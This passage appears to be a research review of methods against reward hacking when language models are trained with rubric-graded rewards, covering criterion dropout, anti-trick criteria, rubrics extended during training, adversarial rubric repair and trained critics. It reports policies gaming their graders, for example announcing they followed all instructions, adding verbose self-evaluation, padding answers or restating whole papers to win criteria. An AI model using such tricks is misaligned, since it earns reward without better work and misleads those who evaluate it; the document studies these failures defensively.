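All outputs for one prompt must share the same selection of criteria, or *mask*. Suppose two identical discharge letters meet four of six criteria and the program keeps three. With separate masks, the program might score one letter on three criteria it meets, giving it 1, and the other on one it meets and two it fails, giving it 0.33. GRPO would then reinforce one letter and discourage the other. With a shared mask, the two letters always get the same score.

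To see what dropping criteria does to the reward, let *δ<sub>k</sub>* be how far an output is above its group's average on criterion *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* the criterion's weight and *f* the share of criteria dropped. If the program drops each criterion independently, the output's lead over its group, in points, has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

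Suppose a letter leads its group by 6 points on the full rubric and *f* is 0.5. The lead then averages 3 points regardless of its source, but its standard deviation is 3 if it all comes from one criterion and only 1.2 if it comes from six criteria worth a point each. A trick that wins one heavily weighted criterion therefore works only half the time, while a letter that is better on many criteria nearly always stays ahead.

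The researchers offer this argument only as intuition, and it doesn't fully explain why dropout should work. Random noise tends to average out over many updates, so one would expect the policy to learn the trick eventually, just more slowly.

### Criteria that repeat each other

Dropping one criterion has little effect if another rewards the same thing. For example, one RubricHub prompt is a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of the 16 criteria in its rubric reward saying that the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of those three requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If the program drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time.

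*Block dropout* uses a program to group criteria with very similar wording before training. During training, it keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the three criteria about older children are all dropped together about half the time.

The table shows Sonnet's scores for ordinary dropout, in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size | Field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
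|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout are 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The medical gain is fragile because a second dropout run in the same setting scored 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. The researchers did not run dropout twice in any other setting. The science result for the largest policy is more convincing because both dropout rates produced a gain of more than 6 points.

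Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six settings, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the setting that was run twice, and uses the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs as the baseline. Averaging both runs of each method reduces the gain to about 0.9 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping early would have helped more, since the policy without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, ten points above the later average of the best dropout run in the table. Dropout changed the peaks much less than the later scores, so it seems most useful to a developer who lacks a good signal for when to stop training, such as the self-internalization gap.

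In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria led to a slightly lower score than dropping none, possibly because the remaining few no longer covered what matters. The researchers also tried POW3R, which keeps all the criteria but gives more weight to those on which the current outputs differ. It did worse than no countermeasure, at 27.0% against 28.2%. They suspect that it gives the most weight to the criteria the policy is learning to game.

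Randomly dropping rubric criteria mainly reduces critic error. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 88% to 90% of the science criteria with or without dropout, but Sonnet accepted 53.4% with half of them dropped and 46.0% with none dropped. The gains were largest on criteria about substance, such as comparing two approaches. Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as brevity.

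### Criteria against known tricks

A developer who has seen a trick can write a criterion against it. After its policy learned to announce that it had followed all instructions, *AdvancedIF* added two questions to every rubric: whether the response is clean, without oddities such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and whether it is complete, so that the last sentence doesn't break off.

How much such a question discourages self-praise depends on how the program combines the answers. In an equal-weight rubric of ten criteria, failing one removes a tenth of the reward, and self-praise could gain more than that by swaying the critic on the other nine. *AdvancedIF* gave a reward of 1 if an output met every criterion and 0 if it failed any. Huang and colleagues' rule against praise likewise removed the whole reward when an output broke it.

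The strict reward also led to better results on the study's own benchmark. Before training, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 51.4% of the prompts. It reached 58.1% after training with the strict, all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. The benchmark favours the strict reward, though, because both count only answers that meet every criterion.

The researchers report that the two questions solved the problem in their experiments, and that the self-praise and overlong answers returned when they removed the questions. They base this on reading examples and give no count of how often the tricks appeared with or without the questions. This kind of criterion also doesn't address tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

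### New criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, target the specification gap by extending the rubric as the policy changes, to try to catch new faults automatically. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, which nobody would think to forbid in advance, gets the same score as one without it.

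At each training step, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight outputs, and a comparison model writes eight more. The comparison model is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the outputs in pairs, one from each model, and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
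4. The critic, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the outputs on the old and new criteria together.

The researchers give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of many criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. Let *g*<sub>true</sub> be the average training update under the true reward, *g*<sub>rubric</sub> the update under the rubric, and *w*<sub>missing</sub> the weights of the missing criteria. Then

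$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \sum |w_{\text{missing}}|$$

where *C* depends on the policy but not on the rubric. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on how far training can go wrong. The result assumes that the critic grades accurately and that each new criterion really belongs to the true reward. If o3-mini turns a harmless difference into a criterion, the update can get worse.

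They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by language models. The length-controlled column corrects for the judges' preference for longer answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
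| The same, plus fixed universal criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single outputs | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The first column shows a gain of up to 8.6 points over the human rubrics alone, but the gain is between 2.4 and 3.5 points after correction for length. The human rubrics alone seemed to add 16 points before the correction, but added nothing after it. After the correction, the fixed universal criteria, which came from the checklist study by Viswanathan and colleagues, did almost as well as comparisons with the previous step.

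In a separate run on science and mathematics prompts, scores on tests with an answer key also rose slightly. The best version answered 38.1% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, compared with 36.2% for the version that used human rubrics alone, a difference of about four questions.

Rezaei and colleagues did not measure reward hacking directly, for example by tracking a reference judge's score through the run. Some of the new criteria address it, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". But the comparison can reveal only faults that differ between the two models. A habit that spreads slowly would barely change from one step to the next, so comparing with the original model seems safer than comparing with the model from the previous step, even though the two versions scored about the same.

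### Attacking the rubric first

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. *Chasing the Tail* refines a rubric by comparing strong answers, but strong answers seldom exploit it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write answers that exploit the rubric.

RubricArmor alternates between an attack and a repair for up to seven rounds. In the attack, a model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious flaw. The attack succeeds only if the critic gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms that the flaw is there and matters. In the repair, a model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. One simple rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer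 that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repair.

The researchers first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics in this comparison, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| After describing possible flaws, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
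| After writing answers with no deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
| With the *Chasing the Tail* method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The second and third rows show that the method needs both a real answer and a deliberate flaw in it. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench), so the improvement comes from better criteria rather than more of them. This is encouraging, since RubricHub's long rubrics are so repetitive.

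Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge. RubricArmor produced the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It beat *Chasing the Tail* by a modest 0.5 to 1.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Because RubricArmor also led on every measure that corrects for length or style, the researchers see "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. That seems fair, since a policy that hacked the rubric by padding its answers would score worse on these measures. The measures provide little evidence about other kinds of hacking.

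The method can fix only the flaws that its attacker finds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite plays every role except the critic, so the attacker and the judge that confirms its findings may miss the same things. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Claude Opus 5 could exploit rubrics written by much stronger models. Repairs may also introduce mistakes, because the method will change a sound criterion if the judge wrongly confirms a flaw in it.

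### Training the critic

These changes to the rubric don't help much if the critic misapplies it. The obvious remedy is to use a larger critic or one that reasons before scoring, but regrading has shown mixed results. Another is to train the critic on human verdicts. The *AdvancedIF* researchers paid people to check answers criterion by criterion and explain each verdict. They first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to match the verdicts. On new answers, its F1 agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. They also found the trained critic harder to fool than the original, though this finding is again based on reading examples.

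That critic still has to check a fixed list. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, instead trains a critic to find the most likely flaw in each output. For a discharge letter, the critic might propose that the warfarin dose is wrong. An external validator, such as a program with access to the prescription, then checks whether the critic is right. The result is used to train both models. The policy learns to avoid real flaws, and the critic learns to look for other kinds of mistakes as the policy stops making the earlier ones.

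This could help with both kinds of failure. The critic can find faults that no one listed in advance, and it gets no credit for a fault that the validator rejects. In the experiments, *RLAC* improved the accuracy of factual text and the correctness of code more than either checking everything or using a reward model, and it needed fewer checks. But facts and code have something to check against. For an attribute such as "warm", the validator would probably be another language model, which the policy could learn to exploit instead.

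Rubric-ARM (2026) alternates between training a model that writes rubrics and a model that judges answers by them. The training data are pairs of answers with a known preference, so a rubric is good if it leads the judge to the preferred answer. This is meant to fit the criteria to what the judge can apply accurately, which a developer who writes the rubric and picks the judge separately can't do.

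In an outside test by Yang and colleagues, Rubric-ARM's 8-billion-parameter rubric writer scored 68.5% on answer pairs, below the 70.1% for prompting Gemini to write a rubric. It did especially badly on safety, at 74.1% against 89.9%, but beat plain prompting by almost 4 points on the two chat sets, which are closest to open-ended tasks. The test used only half of the method, because GPT-4.1-mini replaced the judge that had trained alongside the rubric writer. Gemini may also be a more capable model.

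### Rubrics that prefer expert writing

All these methods except the human labels use language models to decide what a good answer looks like. Experts could supply that knowledge more directly, but their time is expensive. Ye and Benton (2026) ask experts to grade only a small number of outputs. Their method trains the policy on a proxy reward until over-optimisation sets in, then collects new expert feedback, updates the proxy and repeats the process. At the hospital, a clinician would see the first six-page letters soon after the policy began to write them.

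In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used writing that experts had already published. They first tested whether critics recognise good academic writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both served as writers and judges.

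The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. Under rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, the machine-written sections scored higher every time. The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded sections that restated the whole paper and penalised the human author for leaving things out. Similarly, in the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, rubrics that mostly rewarded inclusion led to long, bloated answers. Here, the length limit ruled out length itself as the cause.

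A model's section isn't necessarily worse than a human's, and the method simply assumes that it is. It then looks for rubrics that agree:

1. One model writes rubrics, following a set of general instructions, and a critic uses them to score the human and machine-written sections.
2. Another model sees where the machine scored higher and revises the instructions, so that the next rubrics favour the human sections "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
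3. After several rounds, the researchers train the policy with the resulting rubrics.
4. They repeat the process with the trained policy as the machine writer, which should expose whatever faults it still has.

A pilot with sections from 13 papers tested new rubrics that rewarded selection and concision more than coverage. The average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the machine-written ones. Most of the change came from the lower machine scores, which could reflect either real faults or a recognisable style.

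The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B for two rounds, with a much larger Qwen model as the critic. They reserved a third set of rubrics for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human authors score 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
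| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Li and colleagues rank each writer by its lowest score, which puts the trained model first, at 9.6. On the third rubrics alone, the fairest test of the three, it improved by 1.2 points and tied with Claude Opus 5.5, an impressive result for a model of its size. In the second column, eight of the ten models tested scored above the human authors, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that these rubrics can be used to recognise expert writing. The rubrics may mainly measure the faults of one policy, or GPT-5.6 may have applied them differently from the critic that helped to produce them.

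The method also worked on stories. One round of training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, the highest of any model tested, though the test used the same kind of rubrics as the training. On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to the critic used in training, which seems to have been too weak to apply those rubrics well. In a separate comparison, a smaller Qwen critic scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections higher than human-written ones, even with the improved rubrics.

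When Meta first published this work in September 2026, the researcher Jason Weston announced on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons, in which the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories.

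The sample was small, but margins this large are very unlikely to be luck. A bigger weakness is that the judges invented the method. They knew which faults the training was meant to remove, such as sections that summarise the whole paper, so they could probably often guess which model wrote each text. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version. A model trained on an ordinary rubric might have beaten that version too, and the comparison doesn't show whether the trained model writes as well as an expert.

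### Who graded the results

Most of the evidence for these countermeasures relies on language models' judgments. The table separates it from the evidence that doesn't. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Remedy | Main target | Graded by a model | Graded another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping criteria at random | Critic error | Up to +7.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | – |
| Criteria against known tricks, with a trained critic | Critic error | +6.7 (o3-mini) | +0.1 (programs, IFEval) |
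| New criteria from comparisons | Specification gap | +2.4 to +3.5 (AlpacaEval, length-controlled) | +1.4 to +1.9 (answer key, GPQA-Diamond) |
| Repair against attacks | Specification gap | Best in 13 of 15 comparisons (GPT-4.1) | +7.0 in choosing the better answer (labelled pairs) |
| Critic that looks for one flaw | Both | – | More accurate text and code |
| Joint training of rubric writer and judge | Both | – | −1.7 in choosing the better answer (labelled pairs, rubric writer only) |
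| Rubrics learned from expert writing | Both | 8.1 to 9.6, where human authors score 10 (GPT-5.6) | Preferred in 35 of 38 comparisons (its own researchers) |

The rows are not directly comparable. The figures for the *AdvancedIF* and Meta policies compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they include every effect of training, while the figures for dropout and new criteria compare two trained policies. The results on labelled pairs measure the rubrics rather than a policy trained on them, and rubrics that rank answers well don't always work well for training.

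The gains were small when an answer key or a program graded the policy's answers. The larger gains may still be real, because Llama 4 Maverick already scored 89.9% on IFEval, which left little room to improve, and GPQA-Diamond covers only a small part of what the rubrics are for.

The model graders also differed in independence. Sonnet came from a different company than the critic in the dropout runs, and the rubrics it applied shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Physicians had written the medical rubrics, and the science rubrics drew on survey articles. GPT-5.6 also came from a different company than Meta's training critic, but it graded with rubrics produced by the method under test. A policy that had learned to satisfy those rubrics without writing better could therefore score well with both the critic and GPT-5.6. Only Meta's researchers had people compare the finished outputs,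 and nobody outside the team took part.
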